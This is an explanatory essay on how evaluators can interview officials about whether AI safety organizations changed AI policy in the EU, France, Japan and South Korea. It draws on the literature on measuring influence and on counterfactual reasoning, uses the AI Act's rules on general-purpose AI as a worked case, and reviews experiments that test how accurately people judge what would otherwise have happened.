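# Asking officials in Brussels, Paris, Tokyo and Seoul whether AI policy would have differed without an AI safety organization

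## What these interviews ask, and who uses the answers

In a counterfactual interview, an evaluator asks someone who worked on a decision what would have happened without one particular contribution to it. Suppose an evaluator in Brussels meets an official who helped draft rules for AI companies. One clause requires a company to give outside testers fifteen working days with a new model before releasing it. A think tank had published a paper asking for thirty. The evaluator asks whether the clause would exist without the paper. The official says it probably would, because two governments wanted outside testing anyway. But she adds that the first draft gave testers five days, and she remembers nobody else arguing about the number.

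If she is right, the paper made no difference to whether outside testing got into the rules, and it may have added as many as ten days. Her account may also be wrong, perhaps because she is being polite to a visitor or has forgotten the trade association that wrote to her about the same number. Most of the difficulty of these interviews is in telling such possibilities apart. AI safety organizations (the think tanks, research groups and campaigns that try to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI) have a strong interest in the answer, since many of them exist largely to change laws and institutions. They can't test their effect directly, because the same law can't be passed once with the organization and once without it.

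Funders want the answer because they have to decide where the next grant goes. Founders Pledge, which directs donors' money to charities, gave $200,000 towards a six-month task force at Apart Research, a group that tests AI models for manipulative behavior on behalf of the EU's AI Office. The task force is meant to produce metrics that, according to Founders Pledge, the Office needs before its enforcement powers begin. An official in the Office is better placed than anyone at Apart to judge whether the Office would have got usable metrics from somebody else by that date. Grants can be much larger. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience general support* records one of £4 million over three years to a British think tank on extreme risks, with up to £3 million more in matching funds.

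Organizations also review their own work, and scholars study influence for its own sake. Tsui, Hearn and Young (2014), in *Monitoring and evaluation of policy influence and advocacy*, advise evaluators to decide at the start who will use the findings and how. This matters here because different users need different interviews. An organization deciding what to do next year can learn a lot from an official who found its paper useless. But if it commissioned the interviews to persuade a funder, it has a reason to stop once it finds an official who liked the paper. A scholar can learn little from either interview alone and needs to study many decisions, including those for which nobody claims credit.

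### Influence and the counterfactual

Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, gives the usual definition in political science: influence is an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with their preferences. Dür and De Bièvre (2008), in *The Question of Interest Group Influence*, use the word to mean control over political outcomes, which can be either the official positions of public authorities or the way they carry them out. Officials can't observe an ability, so interviews need a narrower definition. Here, influence means the difference an organization's input made to a decision, compared with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without that one input. People can imagine its absence in different ways, so the evaluator has to choose one. Interviews yield only attributed influence, which is the influence people report when an evaluator asks, and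 this may differ from actual influence.

Influence in this sense is different from a share of the credit. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations is a cross-party group in the UK Parliament that promotes long-term policy. In *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, its former coordinator, weeatquince (2025), gave each policy change two scores. The "attribution" score is the group's percentage of all the meaningful outside work, so the scores of all the organizations involved add up to 100%. The "counterfactual" score is the likelihood that the change would not have happened without the group, and these scores can add up to far more than 100%. If ten organizations each took a step without which the change would have failed, each can claim 100%.

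The attribution and counterfactual scores can change independently. For the Scottish Government's plans for a Future Generations Commissioner, weeatquince cut the attribution score from 95% to 45% because other organizations had kept up the pressure since 2021, but left the counterfactual score at 95%. For a new House of Lords committee on risk, together with a government promise to review its risk assessment, the scores were 50% and 67% respectively. An interviewer who asks an official "how much of this was down to them?" is asking for the attribution score, but the funder probably wants the counterfactual one.

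Influence may also leave no mark on the text. Dür points out that a group which fails to move a rule in its direction may still have stopped another group from moving it the other way, which he calls counteractive lobbying. In that case, the correct answer to "what would be different without them?" is that the rule would be weaker, even though the organization appears to have achieved nothing. A group that shaped a proposal before the European Commission published it also has no need to lobby afterwards, so a researcher who looks only at the later stage will conclude that it was idle.

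### Three ways of measuring influence

Process tracing is one of three methods Dür identifies in research on interest groups in the EU. It means checking each step between a suspected cause and an outcome against evidence: what the group wanted, whom it met, how the decision-makers responded, and how closely the result matches the request. A researcher who knows one decision well can weigh rival explanations and press an interviewee on the weak points of a story. But some steps leave no evidence. If the decisive conversation was private, the researcher may mistake the lack of evidence of influence for evidence that there was none. Researchers tend to fill such gaps with interviews, often with whoever is easiest to reach. Dür warns that in Brussels this usually means Commission officials, who may have an interest in promoting one interpretation of events.

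The attributed influence method is to ask people, usually by survey, how influential a group was. The respondents may be the group itself, its rivals or expert observers. The method is cheap, and it covers every channel of influence at once, because a respondent who has seen both the private meetings and the newspaper campaign can count both. Its main weakness is that it measures perceptions. Dür and De Bièvre found that non-governmental organizations working on European trade policy complained of having little influence compared with business, while business lobbyists complained of having little compared with the non-governmental organizations, and both groups can't be right. These surveys also seldom show what a group changed.

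Preference attainment compares the outcome with what the group wanted. In one version, which Schneider and Baltz applied to 15 Commission proposals in four countries, the researcher takes the distance between the group's ideal and the lead ministry's starting position, and subtracts the distance between the group's ideal and the final national position:

influence = |p − x₀| − |p − x₁|

Here p is the group's ideal, x₀ the starting position and x₁ the final one. For the invented think tank, which wanted thirty days and saw the number go from five to fifteen, that gives 25 − 15 = 10 days. The method picks up influence that nobody witnessed, and a researcher can apply it to many decisions. But the result would also be ten days if the think tank had never released its paper and a ministry had changed the number for its own reasons. Every other organization that wanted thirty days would score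 ten as well. Even p is uncertain, because, as Dür and De Bièvre note, people who are bargaining ask for more than they want, so the think tank may have asked for thirty days when it wanted only the fifteen it got.

The counterfactual interview is a version of attributed influence, since it produces one person's judgment. It improves on the survey by asking about a single decision and what would have been different without the organization, which surveys usually miss. A good answer also contains facts ("the first draft had five days in it") that an evaluator can check against drafts, calendars and emails and use in process tracing. The judgment itself remains a perception rather than a measurement.

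Dür recommends combining methods because he thinks process tracing probably underestimates influence and preference attainment probably overestimates it. He cites a design by Arts and Verschuren that compares a group's view of its own influence with the views of other key players and the researcher's own analysis. Officials' counterfactual answers would supply the views of the other key players. Combining methods takes time, and Dür leaves open what to do when they disagree. Bayesian process tracing, which treats each answer as evidence that shifts a probability, offers one approach to that problem.

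### AI policy in the four capitals

Of the four cities, Brussels has the most AI law. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots, have applied since August 2025. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these duties, and its powers to enforce them began in August 2026. Companies can meet the duties by following a Code of Practice. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) places the Code at the center of heated discussions. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes it as a non-binding set of guidelines with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Code is the natural subject for counterfactual interviews in Brussels because it is recent and specific, and outsiders had a formal part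 in writing it.

France has no general AI statute of its own, and the EU's AI Act applies there directly. The national decision most relevant to AI safety came in January 2025, when the government set up INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. INESIA is a network of existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, and is not a new legal entity.

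Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The Act set up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan AI policy and calls for companies to cooperate, but it carries no penalties. Japan's AI Safety Institute had already opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute, and the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later. That law took effect in January 2026 and allows modest fines, though the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. By the end of 2026 all three statutes are in force, the EU's only in part, so officials in each capital can discuss both the finished text and the work of applying it.

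Several organizations say they had a part in these decisions, mostly in Brussels. In LawAI's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the author reports having served in a legal advisory role to the AI Office on the EU AI Act's Code of Practice. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* counts the organization among nearly 1,000 stakeholders who helped to develop the Code. With so many contributors, an evaluator should first suspect substitution, meaning that someone else would have supplied the same input. Access may also have been uneven. According to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), some civil society groups accused the AI Office and the Code's architects of privileging American technology companies, while others praised the process as inclusive but found its speed and technical demands a barrier.

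*Annual Report 2025*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, lists a blueprint for a European AI laboratory modeled on CERN in its "impact showcase". Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had floated that idea in 2024, before the blueprint appeared, so an interviewer should ask what the blueprint changed in the plan. In Paris, The Future Society's *TFS supports the approval of the AI Act* points to an expert consultation that the organization ran for France's AI Action Summit of 2025, with 84 experts contributing to its first part. An interviewer should ask the French officials who organized the summit whether the consultation changed anything there.

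### What evaluators have published so far

Seven English-language web searches for organizations' own reports and funders' evaluations found no published evaluation in which someone asked officials what they would have done without an AI safety organization. The searches did not cover Tokyo, Seoul or the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), so such an evaluation may exist. It would be unusual in any field. *Evaluating advocacy* (Naeve, Fischer-Mackey and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 56 impact evaluations of advocacy programs and found that all of those built on a theory of how the program worked concerned attempts to change the behavior of individuals or groups, not policy.

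Organizations and their supporters do publish other kinds of evidence. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, compares the British campaign group ControlAI with eight other UK campaigns by how fast each recruited politicians. ControlAI had 125 signatories to its statement after sixteen months, with about three staff working on Parliament, which puts it at or near the top. The two writers disclose that they belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, and the ControlAI figures come from ControlAI. The comparison is a fair test of recruitment, but signatures are a step towards influence on policy, and the ministers who could describe the next step had little contact with ControlAI. Over the same period, the writers count about one ministerial meeting on AI with ControlAI and at least 530 with the industry and its allies.

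The self-review by weeatquince goes further, because the author returns to the policy changes years later and lowers the original scores. The percentages are still the author's own estimates. The author calls impact reporting on policy "very poorly done" even within effective altruism, the movement that funds much AI safety work, and complains that organizations list meetings and newspaper mentions as though they were impact.

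The fullest account for Brussels is the European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023), which summarizes written reports from sixteen grantees. The Fund's grantees are mainly digital rights and social justice groups, whose work is closely related to that of AI safety organizations. The European AI Fund's *How to fund public interest work around AI in Europe?* (2021) drew on interviews, but with civil society members, academics and foundations, about needs and funding. The 2023 report lists a dozen positions that grantees had advocated and the European Parliament adopted. This shows preference attainment, with no control for other causes. The grantees wrote their reports in April 2023, before the Parliament voted, but the Fund compiled the summary after it knew the result. The list also describes the Parliament's negotiating position, before governments had bargained over the final Act.

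Some of the claims in it are counterfactual. European Digital Rights, which co-led the coalition of groups working on the Act, wrote that "without this coalition there wouldn't be any of the achievements." An official could hardly confirm or deny a claim that broad. The claim about the Irish Council for Civil Liberties is much easier to check because it concerns a specific change to one document. According to the Fund, the council found technical errors that no other organization had raised, and the Commission addressed them when it asked Europe's standards bodies to draft AI standards. The Commission officials who drafted that request would know whether a colleague had already spotted the errors.

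## Stating the claim and the alternative to be imagined

An official can't check "we shaped the law" against her memory, because the claim doesn't specify which part of the law the organization means or what would otherwise have been there. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, describes a similar problem. He criticizes researchers for treating an event such as the collapse of communism as a variable, when it only becomes the value of one once they name what might have happened instead. The evaluator therefore has to name the clause the organization is supposed to have shaped and what would otherwise have been in its place.

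The evaluator fixes the outcome (a clause, a date, an institution), the input to remove (one paper, one meeting, the organization's entire work) and what stays the same without it. An official can easily imagine that one paper never reached her, but it's much harder to imagine that the whole organization never existed, because its staff would have worked somewhere else, possibly on the same law, and its funders would have given the money to someone else. Fearon expects counterfactual arguments to hold up better for small causes, such as a specific policy decision, than for large ones such as nationalism. But an answer about one paper is less useful to a funder deciding on a grant to the whole organization. A reasonable compromise is to ask about the two or three inputs that the organization thinks mattered most, and to treat any answer about the whole organization as more speculative.

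The official's answer also depends on why the input is missing. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, Virmajoki (2020) asks what would have replaced a breakfast of oatmeal. If there was no oatmeal because nobody had gone shopping, there was probably no bread either. If the children had finished the oatmeal, breakfast would have been bread. Similarly, if a paper is missing because the think tank lost its grant, the think tank's workshop and phone calls are missing too. Virmajoki advises removing only the oatmeal and keeping the rest of the kitchen as it was, so the evaluator should ask the official to imagine that the paper never arrived and that everything else happened as she remembers it.

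### Whether, when and with what content

Suppose an organization says that it helped create Japan's AI Safety Institute. This could mean that without the organization, Japan would have had no institute, would have opened it a year later than February 2024, or would have set up one that only publishes guidance and doesn't test models. Each possibility needs its own question, because an official may be sure that Japan would have set up an institute anyway, since Britain and the United States had just announced theirs, and still think that the organization's seminar persuaded the ministry to include testing.

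Timing is the easiest of these differences to miss. An official asked "would it have happened anyway?" can truthfully answer yes even if it would have happened two years later. Sometimes timing matters most, as with Apart's task force, whose value to the AI Office depends on finishing before enforcement starts. A delay can also change a rule's content, because officials drafting it a year later have different technology and different ministers to consider.

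### Substitution and overdetermination

An official in Tokyo might need a summary of foreign testing methods and get one from a think tank. If her ministry had already budgeted for a consultant to deliver the same summary three weeks later, the think tank's work is a substitute for the consultant's. The work is useful, but its influence is limited to the three weeks saved and any difference in quality between the two summaries.

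Overdetermination occurs when two or more causes are present and any one of them would have been enough. Suppose two organizations write to a ministry in Seoul on the same day about the same loophole, and either letter alone would have persuaded the official to close it. Each organization then has no influence by the counterfactual measure, because the official would have closed the loophole without its letter, although the loophole would have stayed open if neither had written. The counterfactual scores here add up to zero, whereas they added up to far more than 100% in the earlier example of ten organizations that each took a necessary step.

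An official needs different instructions to spot each problem. The evaluator has to say whether others do only what they actually did or may react to the AI safety organization's absence. Virmajoki makes a similar point about the western front of the First World War, where each side countered the other's offensives, so anyone who imagines a different offensive has to say whether the response stays the same. If others do only what they did, the official can notice that a second letter was already on her desk. To consider substitutes, such as a consultant the ministry would otherwise have hired, she needs to be told that others may react.

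### Rules for a usable counterfactual

Nobody can observe the imagined case, so in Fearon's view the argument for it gets its credibility from general principles and known facts, and the researcher should state both. In the example of the invented clause on outside testing, the evaluator judges that testers would have had five days without the think tank's paper. That judgment relies on the fact that the first draft gave them five days, and on the principle that officials leave a number alone unless somebody objects to it. The evaluator can look up the draft and ask the official whether her unit works that way.

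Fearon also requires what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called cotenability, meaning that the imagined change must be compatible with the facts the argument uses. He illustrates this with a debate in which Stephen Van Evera argued that the First World War would have been much less likely if European leaders had not believed in the advantages of striking first. Scott Sagan replied that purely defensive armies might have been unable to protect their allies credibly, which could have led to other wars. If removing one cause changes something else that affects the outcome, the comparison no longer isolates that cause. Fearon adds that an imagined case is easier to defend when it needs fewer changes.

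He rejects the common objection that the imagined change could never have happened. An official may say "but they were always going to write to us". That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether the email made a difference. The evaluator can ask her to imagine that the email never arrived.

Tetlock and Belkin's *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996) proposes six criteria that overlap with Fearon's advice. The researcher should name the cause and the outcome clearly and change one cause at a time. The links between them should be consistent with one another and with the imagined starting point. The story should change as few established facts as possible. The links should also fit established theory and statistics, and they should have implications that the researcher can test elsewhere. If an official says that amendments proposed in the last month hardly ever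 survive, the evaluator can count how many did. If she says that her unit accepts any number that comes with a worked example, the evaluator can check whether it did so in other laws.

*What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, a 2000 review in *World Politics*, finds many of the criteria in such lists unrealistic and too restrictive, and offers eight others. It also describes the difference between factual and counterfactual arguments as one of degree, because both depend on assumptions, logic and evidence. Virmajoki suggests that researchers map several possible histories instead of looking for the single right one. The rules about clarity, few changes and stated links suit interviews because an official can follow them without training. The evaluator can check consistency with theory and statistics afterwards.

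### The Future of Life Institute and general-purpose AI

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from transformative technologies, is a good test of these rules because it lobbied on the AI Act from the first draft. The claim is that it helped to bring general-purpose AI into the Act. The treatment of such AI changed several times:

| Date | Text | General-purpose AI |
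|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No separate rules; duties depend on what a system is for |
| November 2021 | Compromise text in the Council | Named, and exempt |
| May 2022 | French presidency's text in the Council | Duties for developers |
| December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Duties kept, with details left to the Commission |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Separate duties for foundation models |
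| 2024 | Adopted Act | A chapter on general-purpose AI models, with extra duties where they pose "systemic risk" |

Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the AI Act inside the Commission, listed a limited scope in use cases among his original objectives in slides for a talk in Zurich (Mazzini (2025)). According to the Mozilla Foundation, this exempted the developers of general-purpose models from several of the law's requirements. The Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, then wrote the exemption into the text. *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the new article. Selling a general-purpose system would not in itself bring it under the Act, but a company that gave such a system a regulated purpose would have to meet the Act's requirements.

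General-purpose AI therefore first entered the text as an exemption, which the Institute opposed. The Institute's lobbying in 2021 may have helped to raise the question of how to treat such AI, but the outcome the Institute can claim is the change from exemption to duties in May 2022. France, which then held the Council's six-month presidency and chaired its work, proposed that developers show appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain a risk management system. Jones (2022), in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, reported this under the heading "France backs major FLI position" and added that the Institute had advocated the change since the Commission's first draft. He wrote six months before ChatGPT's release, so he wasn't claiming credit for a topic that had already become fashionable. But he describes only preference attainment, meaning that the proposal matched what the Institute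 wanted, and doesn't say that anyone in Paris acted because of the Institute.

The inputs that he and the Institute mention also need checking against the dates. Just before the French proposal, the Institute held a workshop on general-purpose AI for parliamentary assistants. But they work for the Parliament and the French text came from the Council, so the workshop could only have affected it indirectly. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), dated the same month, makes recommendations on Articles 4a, 4b and 4c. The Commission's proposal had no articles with those numbers. The Institute may have been suggesting new ones, but more probably it was commenting on a draft that already had them, in which case the paper can't be the reason they were there. Earlier contacts with French officials would be more likely influences.

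Others were also making the argument. At a hearing in the Parliament on 21 March 2022, Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, compared a European company that builds on a general-purpose system to an Airbus that has to fit an engine it is not allowed to look inside. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, introduces him only as a physicist at MIT. It reports that Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, also wanted the checks done at the supplier, and that Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organization ALLAI, explained how EU law could cover such systems. A French official who remembers the argument may have heard it from any of them, so the interviewer has to consider both substitution and overdetermination.

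### ChatGPT as the rival cause

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its popularity surprised EU legislators (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). The release can't explain the French text, which came half a year earlier. It can hardly explain the Council's agreed position either, since Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports from an interview with Mazzini that the Council was a week from finishing when ChatGPT appeared.

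Mazzini nevertheless told the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS, "Without ChatGPT, the chapter on general-purpose AI models (GPAI) would never have existed." He was in a position to know, and this directly answers a counterfactual question. His answer may be consistent with the dates, though it seems to contradict them. The Council's 2022 text regulated general-purpose *systems* through the Act's existing high-risk requirements, whereas the final Act has a separate chapter on *models*. Mazzini could be right about the chapter even if some duties for general-purpose AI would have survived without ChatGPT.

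Mazzini's account still needs some care because he now wants to stop the law or change it substantially, and a story in which alarm and haste produced the chapter suits that view. Erixon's *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?* also reports that he described people in the EU panicking over ChatGPT, but it draws on the same interview as Silicon Continent, so the two reports count as one piece of testimony. A reader commented on Silicon Continent's article that more than ChatGPT was at play. The German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung provides better support. Introducing its event *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe's AI policy?* in the spring of 2023, before anyone knew how the Act would turn out, it said that ChatGPT had turned Europe's efforts to regulate AI on their head.

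Kai Zenner, assistant to the German MEP Axel Voss, says in a podcast by the law firm Hogan Lovells that generative AI was a difficult topic because it came after the Commission's proposal, so the Parliament had to catch up. He told Sickinghe, in *AI Act in progress*, that the negotiators never had time to discuss the copyright rules for foundation models in depth. Under that kind of pressure, an organization that offers finished wording may have more influence than usual, or nobody may have time to read it. In both interviews Zenner credits earlier work at the OECD, and in the podcast also at UNESCO, the G7 and the G20, but he mentions no advocacy group. Neither interviewer asked him who had influenced the text, so his silence is very weak evidence that no such group did. He also argues, in slides on the Act (Zenner), that sharing responsibilities along the supply chain is better than the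 Commission's original focus on the companies at its end. The Institute held a similar view in 2022, so it is a plausible source for the idea, but this doesn't show that it was one.

The content of the final chapter raises another possibility. In March 2023 the Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. TVBS links that letter, together with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, to the "systemic risk" rules in the Act. The letter reached the policy debate, but so did warnings from others. *A law for foundation models*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, cites it alongside a letter from the Center for AI Safety and warnings from Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ian Hogarth.

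Similar wording can also mislead. For the final negotiations, the Future of Life Institute (2023) proposed a definition covering a general-purpose system however it reaches the market, and the final Act's definition of a model has a comparable phrase. But the Council's text of December 2022 already contained such a phrase, so the Institute probably borrowed from the legislators.

### Three questions an official could answer

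Fearon notes that a researcher who wants to rank two causes needs at least two imagined histories, one for each cause without the other. Mazzini has described the history without ChatGPT. In the statements above, neither he nor Zenner describes the history with ChatGPT and without the Institute, which is the one that matters here. The two causes may even both have been necessary. A cautious evaluator would put three questions, leaving the final wording for later:

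1. Suppose that French officials had received nothing from the Institute before May 2022, and that everyone else had acted as they did. Would the French text still have included duties for developers of general-purpose AI?
2. Suppose that the French text had kept the exemption. When would duties for developers first have appeared, if at all, given that ChatGPT came out that November?
3. Suppose that the Institute had not published its letter in March 2023, but that ChatGPT and the American executive order had come as they did. Which duties for the most powerful models would be missing from the Act, or weaker?

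The people who could answer the first question worked for the French presidency, while the other two questions are better suited to people who followed the negotiations through 2023. The answers have to be read together. If the French would have kept the exemption without the Institute, but the Parliament would have added duties in June 2023 anyway, then the Institute brought the duties forward by about a year. That year may have mattered little, or it may have given the negotiators a text to build on when ChatGPT arrived. The interviewer could ask a further question to find out which.

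### Whether to ask about attribution at all

Many evaluators of advocacy prefer contribution analysis to such questions. The evaluator writes down how the work was supposed to lead to the change, gathers evidence for and against that account, and revises it. Kane, Levine and colleagues set out the steps in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work* and include rival explanations among the things to test. The result is a judgment of whether the organization played a credible part, with no estimate of what would have happened without it. The argument for stopping there is that a law comes out of bargaining among many people, so naming one of them as the cause distorts how it came about.

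On Think Tanks' *Say it with confidence* (2025) argues that confident testimony from a varied group of well-informed insiders is evidence of impact. The writer had told clients for years that "attribution is a mirage", but then interviewed dozens of ministers, researchers and others about a health research alliance at the World Health Organization. Many of them made the counterfactual claim that certain changes would not have happened without the alliance. The writer points out that the project wasn't an evaluation. Some interviewees may also have owed grants or connections to the alliance, so their confidence alone doesn't establish its impact.

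Fearon would say that the contribution camp can't avoid counterfactuals either. Outside experiments, he argues, any claim that one thing caused another rests on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise, and saying that a paper "contributed" to a clause is a claim of this kind. He also argues that many things satisfy "without this, no law" but deserve no credit, just as Cleopatra's nose doesn't explain the First World War, even if the war depended on it. If the ministry's mail server had failed, the letter wouldn't have arrived, but that is no reason to fund the server as a way of influencing AI policy.

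The case for asking about contribution is strongest when an outcome is overdetermined. In the example of the two letters to Seoul, an evaluator who asks only the counterfactual question will find that each organization made no difference, and will report that neither did anything. Asking first how each letter affected the draft reveals both contributions. The next question depends on who wants to know. A funder of one organization needs to know what would have happened without that organization's letter, while a funder of both should ask what would have happened without either letter.

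## How accurate people are about what would otherwise have happened

Researchers who study job training, business grants and political opinion can check people's answers about what would otherwise have happened in a way that evaluators of laws can't. They give something to people chosen at random and nothing to the rest, whose average outcome shows what would have happened without it. They can also ask people what they think would have happened and compare the answers with the measured effect. In four studies that did this, the answers ranged from accurate to within about two percentage points to almost unrelated to the measured effect.

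### Asking whether something helped

Many surveys ask participants whether a program helped them. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2006), in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, tested such a question using the Job Training Partnership Act, the main US employment program for disadvantaged people in the 1980s and 1990s. An experiment in the late 1980s randomly assigned 20,601 applicants, about two-thirds of them to the program. About 18 months later, interviewers asked participants whether the program had "helped you get a job or perform better on the job".

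People answered only yes or no, so the three economists couldn't subtract the answers from the measured effect. Instead, they checked whether the people who said yes were the ones the program had helped most. An experiment can show only average effects, so they estimated individual effects in two ways. The first measured the effect separately for different kinds of applicant. The second assumed that everyone would have had the same earnings rank without the program. The effect on the person with the tenth-highest earnings among those accepted would then be the difference between their earnings and the tenth-highest earnings among those turned away. Neither estimate was strongly related to the answers.

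The answers did follow cruder signs of success, such as whether someone's earnings had risen since before the program, how they were doing in the labor market, and which kind of training they had received. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox's later book, *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (2021), compares three experiments. In two of them, the answers were essentially unrelated to the effects. In the third, a welfare program in Connecticut, there was a modest positive relationship, mainly among older participants, which Smith, Whalley and Wilcox suspect is explained by a differently worded question.

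They offer two interpretations. The trainees may have been answering a different question, since "helped" can refer to any benefit over any period, and they may have answered it correctly. Or they may have reasoned as "lay scientists", comparing their lives before and after the training and ignoring everything else that had changed, or relying on a general belief, such as that expensive services do more good. An official could reason the same way. If a clause changed after a long, carefully argued paper arrived from a think tank, she may conclude that the paper changed the clause.

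### Asking for the view without the information

Pollsters often ask whether some piece of news made people more or less likely to support a politician. Graham and Coppock (2020), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, point out that people then have to work out, for a single answer, how much they support the politician now, how much they would have otherwise, and which is greater. They propose asking two questions instead. The interviewer reminds people of the news and asks for their present view, then asks them to imagine they didn't know the news and answer again. The difference between the two answers is the effect people believe the news had on them.

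They tested both versions with ten pieces of information that few respondents would already have known. One concerned Tony Cornish, a former Republican state legislator in Minnesota. A colleague had accused him of sexual harassment, which he denied. Some respondents read a short biography that included the accusation, and others read one that left it out. Both groups then rated how likely they would be to vote for him on a seven-point scale. The accusation lowered his rating by 2.01 points among Republicans and made almost no difference among Democrats (0.02 points), probably because few of them would have voted for him anyway.

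Answers to the pollsters' question wrongly suggested that the accusation hurt Cornish more among Democrats than among Republicans. Of the Democrats, 87% said it made them less likely to support Cornish, while 57% of Republicans said it had no effect. The two-step question correctly showed a larger loss among Republicans, but its estimate of 1.07 points was nearly a full point too low. Its estimate for Democrats, a loss of 0.49 points, was about half a point too high.

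Across 20 comparisons (ten pieces of information, each in two parties), answers to the pollsters' question got the direction of the effect wrong in 12, and answers to the two-step question in 3. In those 3, neither the experiment nor the answers showed an effect distinguishable from zero. Some of the 12 errors also concern tiny effects, whose direction is partly a matter of chance, but even then answers to the pollsters' question could indicate a large change where there was hardly any. For example, Democrats and Republicans who read a list of provisions from the 2017 tax law said it had moved them strongly in opposite directions, whereas the experiment found small effects in both parties, neither distinguishable from zero.

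Graham and Coppock attribute much of the error to response substitution, or answering a question other than the one asked. Democrats who said that the accusation had turned them against Cornish may have meant only that they opposed him. When the researchers let people state their present view first, the share reporting any change fell by 10 percentage points. An official asked "did their paper influence you?" may likewise use her answer to say that she thinks well of the think tank, so the evaluator should first ask what she thinks of it.

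The two-step question is better, but it still isn't reliable. Its estimates differed significantly from the measured effect in 6 of the 20 comparisons, and its inventors describe it as a measure of what people believe about the effect. The test was also easier than an interview about a law, because the respondents had read the information only moments earlier. Graham and Coppock expect the two-step question to be more accurate than the pollsters' version for older events too, but they have no experiment on such events to compare it with.

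### Asking people to imagine the opposite result

Respondents had far more at stake in a test based on Nigeria's YouWiN! competition. *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (McKenzie 2015) reports that the organizers drew 729 winners at random from 1,841 semi-finalists and gave each about $50,000. Three years after applying, winners who had planned a new firm were 37 percentage points more likely to be running a business than comparable losers.

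McKenzie (2018), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, then asked winners and losers to imagine the opposite result. According to the survey wording published by the World Bank, he asked losers for "the percent chance (out of 100) that you would be running a business today" if they had won. He asked winners, among other things, "how many employees in total do you think you would have today" if they had lost. Both groups also estimated what their monthly sales would have been.

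The losers were reasonably accurate about whether they would be running a business if they had won. McKenzie cautions that this may have been easy, because the effect was close to the largest possible, and when almost every winner runs a firm, "almost certainly" is a good guess. But the losers greatly overestimated how much the prize would have helped their firms to grow. The winners overestimated its effect on both survival and growth, so they were too pessimistic about how they would have done without it. The answers also did not correctly rank the groups of entrants by how much they had benefited. That should worry a funder who hopes to use interviews to choose between organizations, since a correct ranking would be useful even if every answer were too high.

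Brudevold-Newman, Honorati and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid the problem in *A Firm of One's Own* by asking people about others. Their experiment included 905 women aged 17 to 20 from three poor neighborhoods in Nairobi. Two in five could join a "microfranchising" program, which provided training, equipment and a mentor to help them start a salon or a food cart. One in five received a cash grant of $239, and the rest got neither. In the second year after the programs, the researchers asked women in the first two groups to think of 100 similar women from their neighborhood who had applied but not got in, and to say how many were running their own business. They then asked the same about 100 women who had got in. The difference between the two answers is the effect the women believed the program had. The researchers also asked a second pair of questions about paid work for others.

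| Program and outcome | Measured effect | Believed effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franchise, own business | +11.2 | +12.3 | +1.1 |
| Grant, own business | +12.3 | +10.6 | −1.7 |
| Franchise, paid work | −1.6 | −3.6 | −2.0 |
| Grant, paid work | −5.2 | −6.6 | −1.4 |

All figures are in percentage points. Brudevold-Newman and colleagues call these beliefs "remarkably accurate", which is true of averages over a few hundred women, partly because the method lets errors cancel. Women in the franchise program underestimated how many women in each set of 100 did paid work, so most of the error disappeared when the researchers subtracted one number from the other.

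The researchers also asked the women how likely they themselves would have been to run a business without the program. Women in the franchise program put this at 39.9% on average. In fact, only 24.3% of the women who got neither program were running one, and even among the women offered the franchise the share was just 36.1%. Taken literally, the answers mean that the program reduced the number of women in business by 3.8 points. A simplified version of the researchers' formula shows where the error comes from:

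implied effect = e + (c − b) − s

Here e is the true effect and c is the actual share of women in business without the program. b is the share of similar women that participants believe are in business without the program, and s is how much higher they rate their own chances than those of such women. The raw difference between the franchise women and the women who got neither program was 11.8 points (11.2 after adjusting for their backgrounds). The franchise women put b at 25.9%, close to the actual 24.3%, so the formula gives 11.8 + (24.3 − 25.9) − 14.0 = −3.8. Nearly all of the error comes from the 14 points by which they rated themselves above similar women.

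The women who received cash made the same mistake on a smaller scale. They put their own chances at 30.9%, compared with 27.2% for similar women, and their answers implied an effect of about 6 points, half the measured one. Brudevold-Newman and colleagues attribute the mistake to hindsight bias, because a woman who runs a salon finds it hard to remember that she might not have. They also suggest that the training and mentoring changed how the franchise women saw themselves, which the cash did not do.

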